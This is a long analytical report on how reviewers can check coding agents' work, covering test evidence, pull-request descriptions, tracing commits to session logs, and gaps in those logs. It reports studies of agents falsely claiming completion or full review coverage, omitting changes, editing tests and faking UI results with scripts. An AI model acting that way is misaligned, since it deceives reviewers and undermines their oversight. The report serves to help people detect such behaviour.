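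Gao's flush bug is a small example of the difference. The test used a stand-in for real output that accepted flush commands. Django also supports outputs that can only write, and Qwen's version crashed on those because it now tried to flush after every write. With the correct repair in place, the test still passed after Gao removed its flush command, apparently because Python flushed the output while discarding an object the test no longer needed. When Gao kept the object in memory, the test failed. A server that runs for weeks may keep such an object, so it couldn't rely on that accidental flush.

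Running the agent's tests on another machine is a fairly easy way to look for such dependence, provided that the tests still exist. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tried this on 6,724 patches. It could not extract a separate test for 3,777 of them, in some cases because the agent had deleted the temporary script it used. When that happens, the terminal log is the only evidence that the test ran. Of the 2,945 patches that the study could test, 450 failed the agent's own tests. Differences between machines may explain some of these failures, but some of the tests may never have passed.

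### Screenshots and recordings

A screenshot is often better evidence than a test for a change to a page's colours or layout. Jules took screenshots when the user asked it to check its work, according to Google's *Jules can test web-apps and show you the results* (2025). From late August 2025, Google also displayed images in the diff, so a reviewer could see a committed screenshot next to the code. A screenshot shows one page at one moment in one window size, so a button that looks right in it may still do nothing when clicked.

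Video covers some of that gap. In its undated guide to test recordings, Cognition describes how Devin can test an application after opening a pull request. Devin reads the diff and surrounding code, picks the most important path through the application and sends the user a short plan. Once the project's automated checks have passed, it records itself working through the plan in the browser and adds labels to the video. Cognition wants a short recording that makes a reviewer think "yep, it works", and recommends ordinary test suites for more exhaustive testing. That division of labour is reasonable, but Devin chooses the path, so if it misunderstood the request, the video may show the wrong feature working. Like a test run, the video also covers only the code that existed when it was recorded, so a later commit may need a new one.

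Devin marks each expected result as passed, failed or untested (Pesok, 2026, *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*), but these labels are less trustworthy than the video. Pesok, who works on this feature at Cognition, found that Devin misreports its findings less often if it writes down what it expects just before each action. He gives no figures, but the finding is plausible, since it is harder to explain away a surprise after committing to a prediction. A reviewer can use the labels to find the right moment in the video and then judge the result from the picture.

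Pesok also acknowledges two ways this testing fails. A pop-up message may appear and vanish between two screenshots, leaving the model unsure whether it ever appeared. Models also sometimes run JavaScript in the page to produce a result instead of clicking through the interface. The final screen then looks correct even if the button that should lead to it is broken, so it's worth checking that the cursor clicks something.

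Editing the video also removes some evidence. Cognition's software shortens idle periods, slows the video around labelled moments and zooms in on the cursor. This makes a long test watchable, but a reviewer can't tell from the edited video whether a page took half a second or ten seconds to load, and a fault outside the zoomed area may not be visible.

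## How far can a pull-request description be trusted?

Suppose the agent from the rounding example opens a pull request whose description repeats the agent's closing message: "Fixed the rounding of discounted prices. All tests pass." A colleague who never saw the session has to decide whether to merge the change. The description takes a few seconds to read, and on a busy project it may be the only record of the work the colleague reads.

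Besides being short, a pull-request description can explain the purpose of a change, which is often impossible to work out from the diff or the terminal log. In the rounding example, if the description had mentioned rounding to the nearest five cents, the colleague would at least have known which rule to look for in the code.

The model under review wrote the pull-request description, so if it misread the request, the mistake will probably appear in both the description and the code. People also describe their own work, but they usually have a reputation on the project to protect.

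### What the four agents write

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of public pull requests by coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes the first version, which contains 456,535 pull requests opened up to 22 June 2025. About 90 per cent are from Codex, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects Codex. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the enlarged version, which runs to 1 August 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests. It includes a curated set of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks).

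Both versions cover Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A later release adds Jules and runs to November 2025 (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*). The main studies of pull-request descriptions use the curated set, which doesn't include Jules.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compares the agents' writing styles. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, in keeping with OpenAI's launch instructions. Copilot wrote long descriptions with many blocks of code. Devin used few headings, split its work into many commits, and followed a common convention for titles in which a bug fix starts with "fix:". The study measured formatting, length and tone, but not whether a description explained the reason for a change or stated a known limit, which would matter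 more to a reviewer.

The name above the description also depends on the product. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, while Codex uses the account of the developer who started the task. A colleague may therefore see that developer's name above a description the developer didn't write and may not have read closely. The branch name can be a better clue that an agent wrote the pull request. Li and colleagues found Codex's pull requests by searching for branches that start with "codex/", and *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) lists similar signs for Copilot.

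| Product | Account that opens the pull request | Sign that researchers search for | Style of description, December 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The developer's own | Branch name starting with `codex/` | Headings and lists |
| Copilot | Bot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`; commits by `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` | Long, with many code blocks |
| Devin | Bot | Author `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | Conventional titles, few headings or lists |
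| Jules | Not covered by these studies | Not covered by these studies | Not covered by these studies |

The data behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) has a category for Jules, so it would be a reasonable place to start a study of Jules's descriptions. It covers May to November 2025, with agents identified by their branch names, accounts or first commits.

A description can also become outdated when the code changes. In a public example from Li and colleagues, Copilot took on an issue and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer then asked for a change, and Copilot made another commit and replied. Anyone who reads the pull request after such an exchange should check whether the description covers the last commit. If it doesn't, they can follow the session link in that commit's message.

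### How closely do people review these pull requests?

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests from projects with more than 500 stars to about 6,600 human ones from the same group of projects. The table shows their results alongside those of Watanabe and colleagues for the larger curated set.

| Author | Merged, projects with over 500 stars | Median time to merge in those projects | Merged, projects with over 100 stars |
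|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours | Not covered |
| Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours | 82.6% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours | 43.0% |

Codex's merge rate differs by 17 percentage points between the two sets, so neither figure is a fixed property of the product. Speed comparisons also vary. Copilot's accepted pull requests took over four times as long as human ones in the first set, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that every agent it examined was faster than people on average.

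In the curated set, the median Codex pull request closed 0.02 hours (just over a minute) after it opened, which is too short to review much code. But Codex users could inspect the diff before opening the pull request, where the researchers could not observe them.

Li and colleagues worried that such speed might mean superficial review. If so, developers would probably revert more of Codex's changes later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. This is reassuring about Codex, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. In the popular projects, 21.3 per cent of Codex's pull requests were documentation, compared with 7.8 per cent of the human ones, and developers are less likely to revert clumsy documentation than broken code.

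Many pull requests show no sign that a second person read any part of them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 39.7 per cent of pull requests in the curated set drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2 per cent received a formal review. Some of those accounts are bots. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2 per cent of agent pull requests and an even higher share, 75.3 per cent, of human ones. A merge is therefore weak evidence that anybody checked the description.

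A merge is not a very sensitive measure of code quality either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers who switched to newer models, which scored 5 to 18 points higher on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro where both scores were available. Over five upgrades, the developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2). If a clearly better model doesn't change the merge rate, a somewhat better description might not change it much either.

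### Do the descriptions match the code?

The largest direct test is by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They scored 23,247 closed pull requests from the curated set for how well the title and description fit the diff. The score runs from 0 to 1 and has three parts:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

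The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks, for example, whether a description that mentions tests comes with a changed test file. The task-type part compares the description's wording with the kind of task, such as a bug fix. 406 pull requests (1.7 per cent) scored below 0.61 and counted as seriously mismatched.

With these weights, an otherwise perfect description can fall below the threshold only because of file types, where a zero leaves 0.6. A zero in either of the other parts leaves 0.7. The invented rounding description would almost certainly pass even though 328 tests never ran, which the score cannot detect. The description and the diff are both short, the description mentions tests and a test file changed, and it reads like a bug fix.

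The researchers tested their method against 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. About three quarters of the flagged cases were real mismatches, but the method found only 55 per cent of the mismatches in the sample. The 1.7 per cent is therefore best read as a rate of conspicuous mismatches, and it is probably an underestimate. An alternative method that used a language model to compare the meaning of the texts did much worse, flagging 60 per cent of all pull requests. More than nine in ten of its alarms in the hand-labelled sample were false.

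The mismatch rate was 8.7 per cent for Copilot, 0.8 per cent for Codex and 0.4 per cent for Devin. Part of Copilot's higher rate may come from the order in which it works. Li and colleagues measured Copilot's working time from when the pull request opened until the agent finished, so the pull request came before the code. If a session fails halfway, the original description may remain above an empty diff. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for this, including leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". People merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 mismatched pull requests, which also suggests that many were abandoned attempts.

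The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4 per cent, the description claimed changes that the diff didn't contain. Another 22 per cent left out significant changes, and 18.8 per cent had placeholder or incomplete text. Claims of changes that weren't in the diff made up 74 per cent of Copilot's cases. Omissions were the most common problem for Codex and Devin, at about 41 per cent each.

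Omitting a change from the description seems more dangerous than describing one that was never made, because a reviewer who looks for the described change will quickly find that it's missing. A reviewer has no reason to look for a change that the description leaves out, such as the edited price in the rounding test, and will find it only by reading the whole diff.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 647 pull requests by agents with 571 by people. They scored how similar the texts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 versus 0.68), but people's descriptions of the whole pull request scored slightly higher than agents' (0.88 versus 0.86).

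The second comparison is weak evidence of accuracy because an agent writes both the description and the commit messages it is compared with. A high score may only mean that the model repeated itself. The pattern is still plausible, since an agent can describe each commit well but misjudge which ones matter when summarizing them.

### Do the descriptions contain evidence?

Pull requests meant to make code faster are a good test, because a reader can ask for a measurement. Peng and colleagues collected 1,130 such pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people, up to June 2026. Agents reported some validation in 82.3 per cent and people in 80.6 per cent. However, agents used benchmarks less often, in 46.1 per cent of cases compared with 57.2 per cent, and more often argued from the code that it should be faster. This gap had closed by the end of the period.

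Only about half of the pull requests with validation reported a performance figure. Multiplying that rate by the share with validation gives about 42 per cent of all the pull requests reporting a figure, for both agents and people. A reviewer who distrusts an agent's speed-up claim because it lacks a measurement should, by the same standard, distrust most such claims by people.

Agents differed from people in one respect. People reported validation less often for general code cleanup than for changes aimed at a particular resource, such as memory, while agents reported it about equally often for both. A testing section in an agent's description may therefore reflect a formatting habit more than a need to test that particular change.

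### Do reviewers react to a bad description?

In the study by Gong and colleagues, people merged 28.3 per cent of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched the code, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The mismatched ones they merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16 hours for the others. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

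The mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews and comments than the others, averaging 0.42 reviews instead of 0.74. If reviewers had spotted the false descriptions and rejected the pull requests because of them, there would probably have been more discussion. An abandoned session would also produce a false description, little discussion and no merge, and the study doesn't control for whether the agent finished its work.

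Codex is a better guide to what happens when there is a finished change to merge. People merged 62.5 per cent of its 128 mismatched pull requests, compared with 87.2 per cent of the rest. Bad descriptions may have put some reviewers off, but most of these pull requests were still merged.

The evidence on style has the same weakness. Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses and closed sooner. Codex writes the most structured descriptions, but it also makes smaller changes, and the researchers make no causal claim. None of these studies gave reviewers the same code with different descriptions, which would test whether the text itself makes a difference.

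An AI reviewer may well be swayed by a pull request's text. Dautovi and Wu's *VeeReview* (2026) describes a tool that looks for a suitable check for each kind of change in a pull request, such as a test for a changed function. A language model judged three kinds of change, and a fixed rule that ignores the wording judged the fourth. In 1,454 matched pairs, the tool found missing checks less often in agents' pull requests than in people's for all four kinds. After the researchers adjusted for linked issues, included tests and size, the gaps shrank by 34 to 60 per cent, and the gap under the fixed rule was no longer distinguishable from zero.

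Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model's verdict on a pull request depends partly on how the pull request presents the work. Their tool agreed with human labels in only 4 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of change, short of the 80 per cent target. The two human raters agreed only weakly with each other, so the labels were not very reliable either.

### How often do agents claim work they did not do?

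OpenAI knew about this problem when it launched Codex. Its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that in early tests the agent often claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then trained the model on deliberately broken environments, such as ones with important files missing. It penalised results that were inconsistent with the model's actions and rewarded honest reports of obstacles. After this training, the agent correctly admitted that it couldn't finish in 85 per cent of artificial test cases, up from 15 per cent. These figures don't cover ordinary work, where most tasks are possible.

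Developers also track such claims in newer models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's system cards for Claude 5 score "false completion claims", and that the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding traffic. Google isn't on the paper's list of developers that audit this.

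Smyth and colleagues also built a test that is the same for every company's models. They asked 12 models to review a set of files, for example to check a payments service before release, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's working memory. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, a very lenient standard. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

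The models differed in how they reported files they hadn't read. GPT-5.6 Sol read every file in 41 of 100 runs. In the other 59, it falsely claimed full coverage 34 times, didn't mention the gap 22 times and admitted it 3 times. Claude Opus 5 read every file in 39 of 100 runs, falsely claimed full coverage in 36 and admitted the gap in the other 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks. It never read every file in its 40 runs, and in 22 of them it falsely claimed that it had.

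The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The test covers file reviews in command-line programs, so the rates don't carry over directly to a bug fix in Codex's or Copilot's cloud service.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* checked 435 reports from ordinary development work against the session records. Of these, 162 (37.2 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 100 of those contained more than one. The reports were chat messages to the person who gave the task, but an agent that overstates its success in chat could easily repeat the claim in a pull request.

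Two of the study's cases involve pull requests. In both, the agent had done real work, but the pull request didn't contain it. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request hadn't changed. In the other case, the agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but people had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. A reviewer could have caught either mistake by looking at the pull request's list of commits.

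The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (2026). As of September 2026, 68.8 per cent of the collection's sessions used Claude Code, so the 37.2 per cent is not a rate for any of the four products. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 per cent of the problems it found, as Smyth and colleagues report. This share of problems can't be compared with a share of reports.

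| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | The description conspicuously fails to fit the diff | 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests |
| *Knowing When to Stop* | The agent claims verification without a relevant check after its last change | 4.3% and 6.3% of 510 runs, for two versions of an agent |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | At least one false or unsupported claim in the report | 37.2% of 435 reports |
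| Smyth and colleagues | The agent skips files and hides or denies it | 54.6% of 1,140 runs |

The rates differ so much mainly because the studies count different things. The first compares broad features of two texts, the second checks one kind of claim, and the third checks every claim in a report that may contain a dozen. A low rate in a study like the first doesn't imply that someone reading the same descriptions line by line would also find a low rate.

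### What to use the description for

Statements in a description that work is incomplete deserve more trust than statements that it is finished. *AgentSWE* compared agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which said the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that systems trained with rewards for finishing tasks would rarely understate what they finished. A reviewer can usually believe "I could not run the integration tests" but should check "all tests pass".

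The stated purpose is also useful if the reviewer compares it with the original issue or prompt. This takes a minute and can reveal a misreading of the task that would also be built into the agent's own tests.

The diff is a safer starting point than the description for finding out what changed. A reviewer who reads the names of the changed files before the description will notice that the rounding fix also changed `test_discounts.py`. Someone who starts with the description is more likely to look only for what it mentions. Checking the file names first takes almost no extra time on a small pull request. On a large one, few people will read every line, so reviewers inevitably use the description to decide where to look, which makes omissions harder to find.

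## Can a merged line of code be traced back to its session, and for how long?

Suppose somebody merges the rounding fix, and a year later another programmer notices that the shop rounds discounted prices to the nearest five cents. The session log contains the original prompt, which would show whether the user asked for that rule, so the programmer needs a way to trace the line of code back to a session that ended a year ago.

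### From a line of code to Copilot's log

Copilot has the most direct route of the four products from a merged line to its session. The programmer runs `git blame` on the pricing code to see which commit last changed each line, then uses the commit's identifier to look up its message. Since March 2026, Copilot's commit messages have included a line that starts with `Agent-Logs-Url` and gives the address of the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. Git calls such a line a trailer. Trailers have a fixed form, so a team can also collect every log address in a project's history with one short command.

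Older Copilot commits don't have the trailer. For those, the programmer can look up the pull request that contained the commit and give its number to GitHub's command-line tool.

The commit also has an author and a co-author. Git stores the author as plain text, which people can set to any name on their own machines, and the co-author is just another trailer in the message. On Copilot's commits, the author is Copilot and the co-author is the person who started the task, so the programmer at least knows whom to ask. That person may not be the only one worth asking, because other users can prompt Copilot to continue someone else's session. If a colleague asked for five-cent steps in a follow-up, the commit would still list only the person who started the task as co-author.

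Since anyone can type "Copilot" into the author field, Copilot's service also signs its commits. A signature is a code computed from the commit's contents with a secret key. GitHub checks the signature and, if it is valid, shows "Verified" next to the commit. The signature covers the files, the names, the dates and the whole message, including the log address, so it no longer matches if any of these change. A valid signature from Copilot's key is therefore good evidence that the commit came from Copilot's service and has not changed since.

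The signature is not evidence that the rounding is right or that the co-author read the code. It covers only the log's address, so GitHub could change or delete the log and the commit would still show "Verified".

### Devin, Codex and Jules

Devin puts the session link and details about the person who requested the work in the pull-request description, so a programmer has to go from the commit to the pull request to reach the session. On 13 November 2026, Cognition added a setting that lets administrators turn off both the link and the requester details, according to Devin's (2026) release notes. The setting takes effect when a session starts or resumes, so it seems to prevent new links without removing old ones.

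Cognition doesn't give a reason for the setting. It is probably useful for public projects, where a company may not want to publish its employees' names beside links that outsiders can't open. But a colleague who later needs the session then has to search for it in Devin. Each session lists its pull requests, and users can filter sessions by creator, so the search is possible but could be slow in a large company.

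A commit from Devin may also contain lines that a person typed. Users can edit files on Devin's machine during a session, and since 13 November the software has notified Devin of the files they saved so it can take the edits into account. The release notes don't cover whether the later commit credits the person.

Codex pull requests come from the developer's own account, so a programmer tracing a line may first have to recognise the agent's work by its branch name. In 2025, Codex pull request descriptions also commonly ended with a link to the task on OpenAI's website. If the link is missing, the practical option is to ask the developer who ran the task to look through their old tasks.

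Whether a merged line can be traced back to its Jules session depends on a personal setting. Until 19 February 2026, Jules was the sole author of all its commits. Google then added two alternatives (*Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you*, 2026). Users could share authorship with Jules, in either order, or choose "User only", which made them the sole author of code that Jules had written. The choice applied to all of a user's repositories and all types of task, including scheduled ones.

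Google's stated reason was that GitHub's contribution graphs, which show a programmer's activity, left out work that users had started through Jules. It also argued that shared authorship shows reviewers who is directing a change. That is a fair argument for shared authorship, but "User only" has the opposite effect. The same update let Jules repair its own pull requests when automated checks failed and resubmit them without human intervention. With both features on, a scheduled task could apparently produce a commit under the name of a person who had seen neither the failure nor the repair.

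### What breaks the trace

Squashing is probably the most common way to break the link between a merged line and its session. It combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit with its own identifier and message. If the new message includes the old ones, Copilot's log addresses survive in the text, although a command that looks for trailers may miss them. The addresses disappear from the main history if the person merging keeps only the title.

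The original signatures don't carry over either. GitHub signs commits that users create through its website, so a squashed commit may still show "Verified", but that signature comes from GitHub's merge, not Copilot's session. The programmer can usually still trace the code back to its session, because GitHub normally adds the pull request's number to the squashed commit's title, and the pull request page still shows the original commits.

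That recovery depends on the project staying on GitHub. Commit messages move with the repository to another host, but pull requests are stored by the hosting service and may not move. Copilot's trailer is therefore more likely to survive a move than Devin's link, unless the team removes it when squashing commits.

Rebasing, which reapplies a branch's commits on top of newer code, usually keeps the commit messages. But it creates new commits with new identifiers, and the old signatures don't apply to them. Old identifiers stored in a spreadsheet or an audit report would no longer match the main history.

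Ordinary maintenance causes a smaller problem. If someone reformats the pricing file, `git blame` may show the reformatting commit instead of the one that changed the rounding. The programmer can set an option to ignore changes in spacing, or step back through earlier commits.

Code copied by hand is harder to trace. Codex has let users copy its changes to a local machine since its launch, so this is a normal way to use it. If the user pastes the code and commits it, Git records only the user's commit, so someone would have to add the session's address to the commit message by hand.

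Even an intact link is useless if the session no longer exists. According to Google's changelog, Jules users have been able to copy a task's URL and delete the task since July 2025. A developer could paste the URL into a commit message and later delete the session without realising that anyone depended on it.

### Who can open the log, and for how long?

GitHub describes the Copilot trailer as "a permanent link". The address lasts as long as the commit message, but neither the announcement nor GitHub's May 2026 guide to tracking sessions gives a retention period for the log at that address. A company that must be able to explain its code for seven years therefore can't count on the log still being available.

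The guide is also vague about who can open a session link from a commit. A session appears in a user's own list if they started it or prompted Copilot to work on it, but that rule may not apply to links. GitHub recommends the links for code review and auditing, so presumably other members of a project can open at least some of them. A team can check by asking a colleague who had no part in a session to try its link.

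Devin's rules are more explicit. Since 6 November 2026, administrators have been able to share new sessions with the whole account by default, either read-only or with read and write access. They can also limit sharing to the organisation in which the session ran. That limit makes sense for confidential work, but a reviewer elsewhere in the company may then be unable to open the session link. Read-only access seems the better default for later review, because reviewers can't accidentally add to the session they're inspecting.

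For Codex, the answer depends on the customer's plan. In June 2026, OpenAI listed audit logs and data retention controls under its Enterprise and Edu plans. Administrators on those plans can get records of Codex tasks through the Compliance API, a service for programs that monitor or archive company data. OpenAI didn't list these features for its cheaper plans, including Business.

Companies can use retention controls to keep records for less time as well as longer. They might delete old task data to limit the damage from a leak, which would also delete the prompt that explains why a line of code rounds a number. Such a policy may still be right, but the people who set it should know that programmers use these logs to understand old code.

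| Product and date | Route from merged code | Access to the log | How long the log lasts | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, May 2026 | Log address in each commit message | In the session list of users who started or prompted it; rights to open the link not specified | No period in GitHub's guide | Command-line tool, in preview |
| Devin, November 2026 | Link in the pull-request description, unless an administrator turns it off | Set by session visibility; administrators can limit sharing | Readable after the 14-day limit for resuming; no end date given | Daily usage figures through an API for enterprises; no log export in the notes for 9 to 16 November |
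| Codex, June 2026 | Branch name or developer's account; often a task link in 2025 | Administrators through the Compliance API, on Enterprise and Edu plans | Retention controls on Enterprise and Edu plans | Compliance API, on the same plans |
| Jules, November 2026 | Author field, unless set to "User only" | Not specified in Google's changelog | Read-only from November 2027, according to press reports | API and a full account export |

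### The end of Jules

Google announced on Jules's X account in late October 2026 that it would gradually shut the product down. 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, reproduces the statement in translation. Google called Jules an experiment in how asynchronous coding agents could help developers ship faster, and planned to build what it had learned into Antigravity, the development platform it had launched in November 2025. It gave no dates for the shutdown and didn't mention stored sessions, so users couldn't tell from the statement how long their Jules links would work.

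*Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (Hale, 2026), published on 2 November, reports that users can continue working in Jules until 11 November 2027, when the service becomes read-only. That date appears to rest on Hale's report alone. 24tv.ua's *Google закрывает ИИ-агента Jules менее чем через два года после запуска* gives the same date, but it cites TechRadar, which published Hale's article. Planning an archive around the date would be unwise because Google's statement doesn't include it, especially as users can already export their data.

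According to the same reports, the export covers account settings, environment variables, scheduled tasks, connected repositories, saved memories, setup scripts and all sessions. For each session, it includes the prompts, plans, full activity logs and code changes as patches. That is most of the work record, and the prompt alone would be enough to answer the question about the five-cent rule. Environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so anyone who downloads the archive should store it as carefully as they would those.

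Jules users get more lenient terms than users of Firebase Studio, Google's browser-based programming tool. Engadget's *Google is ditching Firebase Studio soon* explains that Google announced that closure in March 2026 and will delete all remaining data on 22 March 2027. Jules users get a read-only period, but the reports give no end date for it. Google will presumably shut down the servers at some point, and the links will then stop working.

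By 6 August 2025, Jules had made more than 140,000 public commits. Those commits will remain after the closure with their dates, messages and authors, as will any pull requests on GitHub. The reasons for the commits will be lost unless whoever ran each session exports it. That could be difficult for a team, because some of those people may have changed jobs, and one developer's account export may not include a colleague's sessions.

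Old Jules sessions may not move to Antigravity either. Antigravity's Remote Agents do a similar job to Jules, working on cloud machines and returning a pull request. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, describes them in Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* but doesn't mention Jules's records, so it is safer to assume that Google won't transfer them.

If commit messages contain no session addresses, a team can connect an exported archive to the code by comparing its patches with the project's history. The command `git patch-id` computes a fingerprint of a set of changes, ignoring line numbers and spacing. If the patch from a Jules session and a commit have the same fingerprint, they almost certainly contain the same changes. Squashing helps because the single squashed commit should match the session's complete patch. The method fails if somebody edited the code between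 the end of the session and the merge, and the team then has to rely on dates and filenames.

### Keeping the record with the code

A team can avoid depending on an agent's maker by storing the session record in its own repository. Two projects from early 2026 work on this problem. Checkpoints, from the start-up Entire, saves an agent's session in Git and links it to the resulting commit. Agent Trace, a draft specification from the makers of the Cursor code editor, defines a common format for recording which lines an agent wrote and which conversation they came from.

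A common format would help a team that uses several agents or switches from one to another, as Jules users now have to, but it doesn't preserve anything by itself. If an Agent Trace record gives only the address of a conversation, somebody still has to keep the conversation available, as with Copilot's trailer.

Storing the full log in Git solves that problem, because every complete copy of the repository then contains the log. If the agent's maker closes the service, the programmer can still read the prompt. The log also moves with the code to a new host, and the team no longer has to ask former employees for exports.

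One drawback of keeping session logs in Git is their size. A team that runs 20 sessions a day, each leaving a 2-megabyte log, would accumulate 10 gigabytes over 250 working days before compression. Text compresses well, but video and screenshots mostly don't. By default, Git downloads a project's entire history to each new machine, but if the logs are on a separate branch, people who only need the code can leave that branch out.

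Leaked secrets are the more serious problem. An agent may print a password while investigating an error, and redaction software may fail to recognise it. If the log is on a company's session page, an administrator can restrict access or delete it. Once the log is in Git, removing the password means rewriting the history, and copies on other people's machines will still contain it. In a public project, strangers may have copied the log within minutes. Prompts can also be sensitive without containing a password, for example if a user pastes in a customer's complaint.

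Most companies therefore seem better off keeping full logs in a separate archive with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the commit. The reference could include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the log changes. A signature like Copilot's would then protect the hash as well as the address, and the programmer could check that the archived log is the one that existed when the agent made the commit.

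A session can continue after a commit, so the hash would have to cover only the part of the log up to that commit. Activities in Google's Jules API don't change, so an archive could save each one as it arrives and calculate the hash at every commit. In a public project, the team could publish the hash and keep the log private.

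## What do session logs leave out?

A hash can show that nobody has changed a log since the session, but not that the log was complete. Suppose the agent that fixed the rounding also ran a script that emailed corrected invoices to 40 customers. The terminal log contains the command and perhaps the word "done", but not the emails, so a reviewer who reads every line still won't know what the customers received.

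Material can be missing for three reasons. Sometimes no software on the agent's side recorded it, as with the emails. Sometimes the service has a record but doesn't show it, as with the model's full reasoning in Codex. And sometimes the reviewer sees a changed version, such as a summary, or a marker in place of a password. A reviewer can ask a company for material it has stored, but can't retrieve material that no software recorded.

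### Never recorded

When a tool call goes to an outside service, the log contains the request and the reply, but not what happens inside the service. The mail service might accept all 40 messages and then fail to deliver half of them. Any log of tool calls has this gap, including those of all four products, so the reviewer has to check the service's own records.

A record of network connections can supply a little of the missing information. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex can export a log of events that includes the connections allowed or blocked by its network proxy, a program that internet traffic has to pass through. If the proxy blocked the connection to the mail service, that attempt sent no emails, but an allowed connection shows only that emails may have gone out. OpenAI gives the settings for a Codex configuration file but doesn't document whether cloud tasks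 offer the same export. Copilot's log shows when its firewall starts. Since 30 October 2026, the card for Devin's network access requests in Microsoft Teams has shown the requested domains and the outcome. No comparable record is documented for Jules.

The terminal log also leaves out what programs started by the agent do, apart from the text they print. For example, `npm test` may start a database, write temporary files and launch further programs. The documentation for the four products does not specify whether any of them records this activity elsewhere.

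The diff doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only files that Git tracks. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of Codex running on the user's own computer, where a code-formatting tool is installed in a folder that Git usually ignores. If an agent altered the tool, the change might not appear in Git's list of changed files, but the user's editor could run the tool later. If a cloud service deletes its machine after the task, the altered tool probably does no lasting harm, but the evidence is lost too.

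What a log covers can also change from one release to the next. On 28 October, Cognition announced that Devin's work log now shows "accessibility computer-use actions", which are certain actions Devin takes to operate a computer. Since 12 November, a session has also shown a row when Devin sets itself a reminder. Cognition doesn't say whether the earlier software didn't record these events or just didn't show them. Either way, if a September log shows none of these events, that is only weak evidence that none happened.

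Finally, the logs of all four products leave out the calculations a language model makes to choose what text to write next. They keep the resulting text. The rounding agent may have been close to repairing the pricing function before it edited the test, but a reviewer will learn this only if the model wrote about it.

### Recorded but not shown

The prompt that reaches the model is longer than the one the user typed. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it as a list of items, each with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server then arranges the list into the final prompt. If the agent ignored part of a request, the reason may be a higher-priority instruction that the reviewer can't see.

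OpenAI publishes some of these instructions. *Multi-agent*, its guide for developers who build on its models, includes the text that OpenAI automatically adds when a model is allowed to start subagents. Developers can't edit or remove this text. It includes a notice to each subagent that it can start subagents of its own, which may explain why a small task produced a surprising number of them. It is not documented whether the page for a Codex cloud task shows such instructions, or whether Copilot, Devin and Jules show them.

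Stored memory is another hidden influence. Devin and Jules both have memory, and since 6 November, programs that start a Devin session through the API can turn memory off for that session and its child sessions. A team that suspects an old preference caused a mistake can run the task with and without memory, although one run of each is weak evidence.

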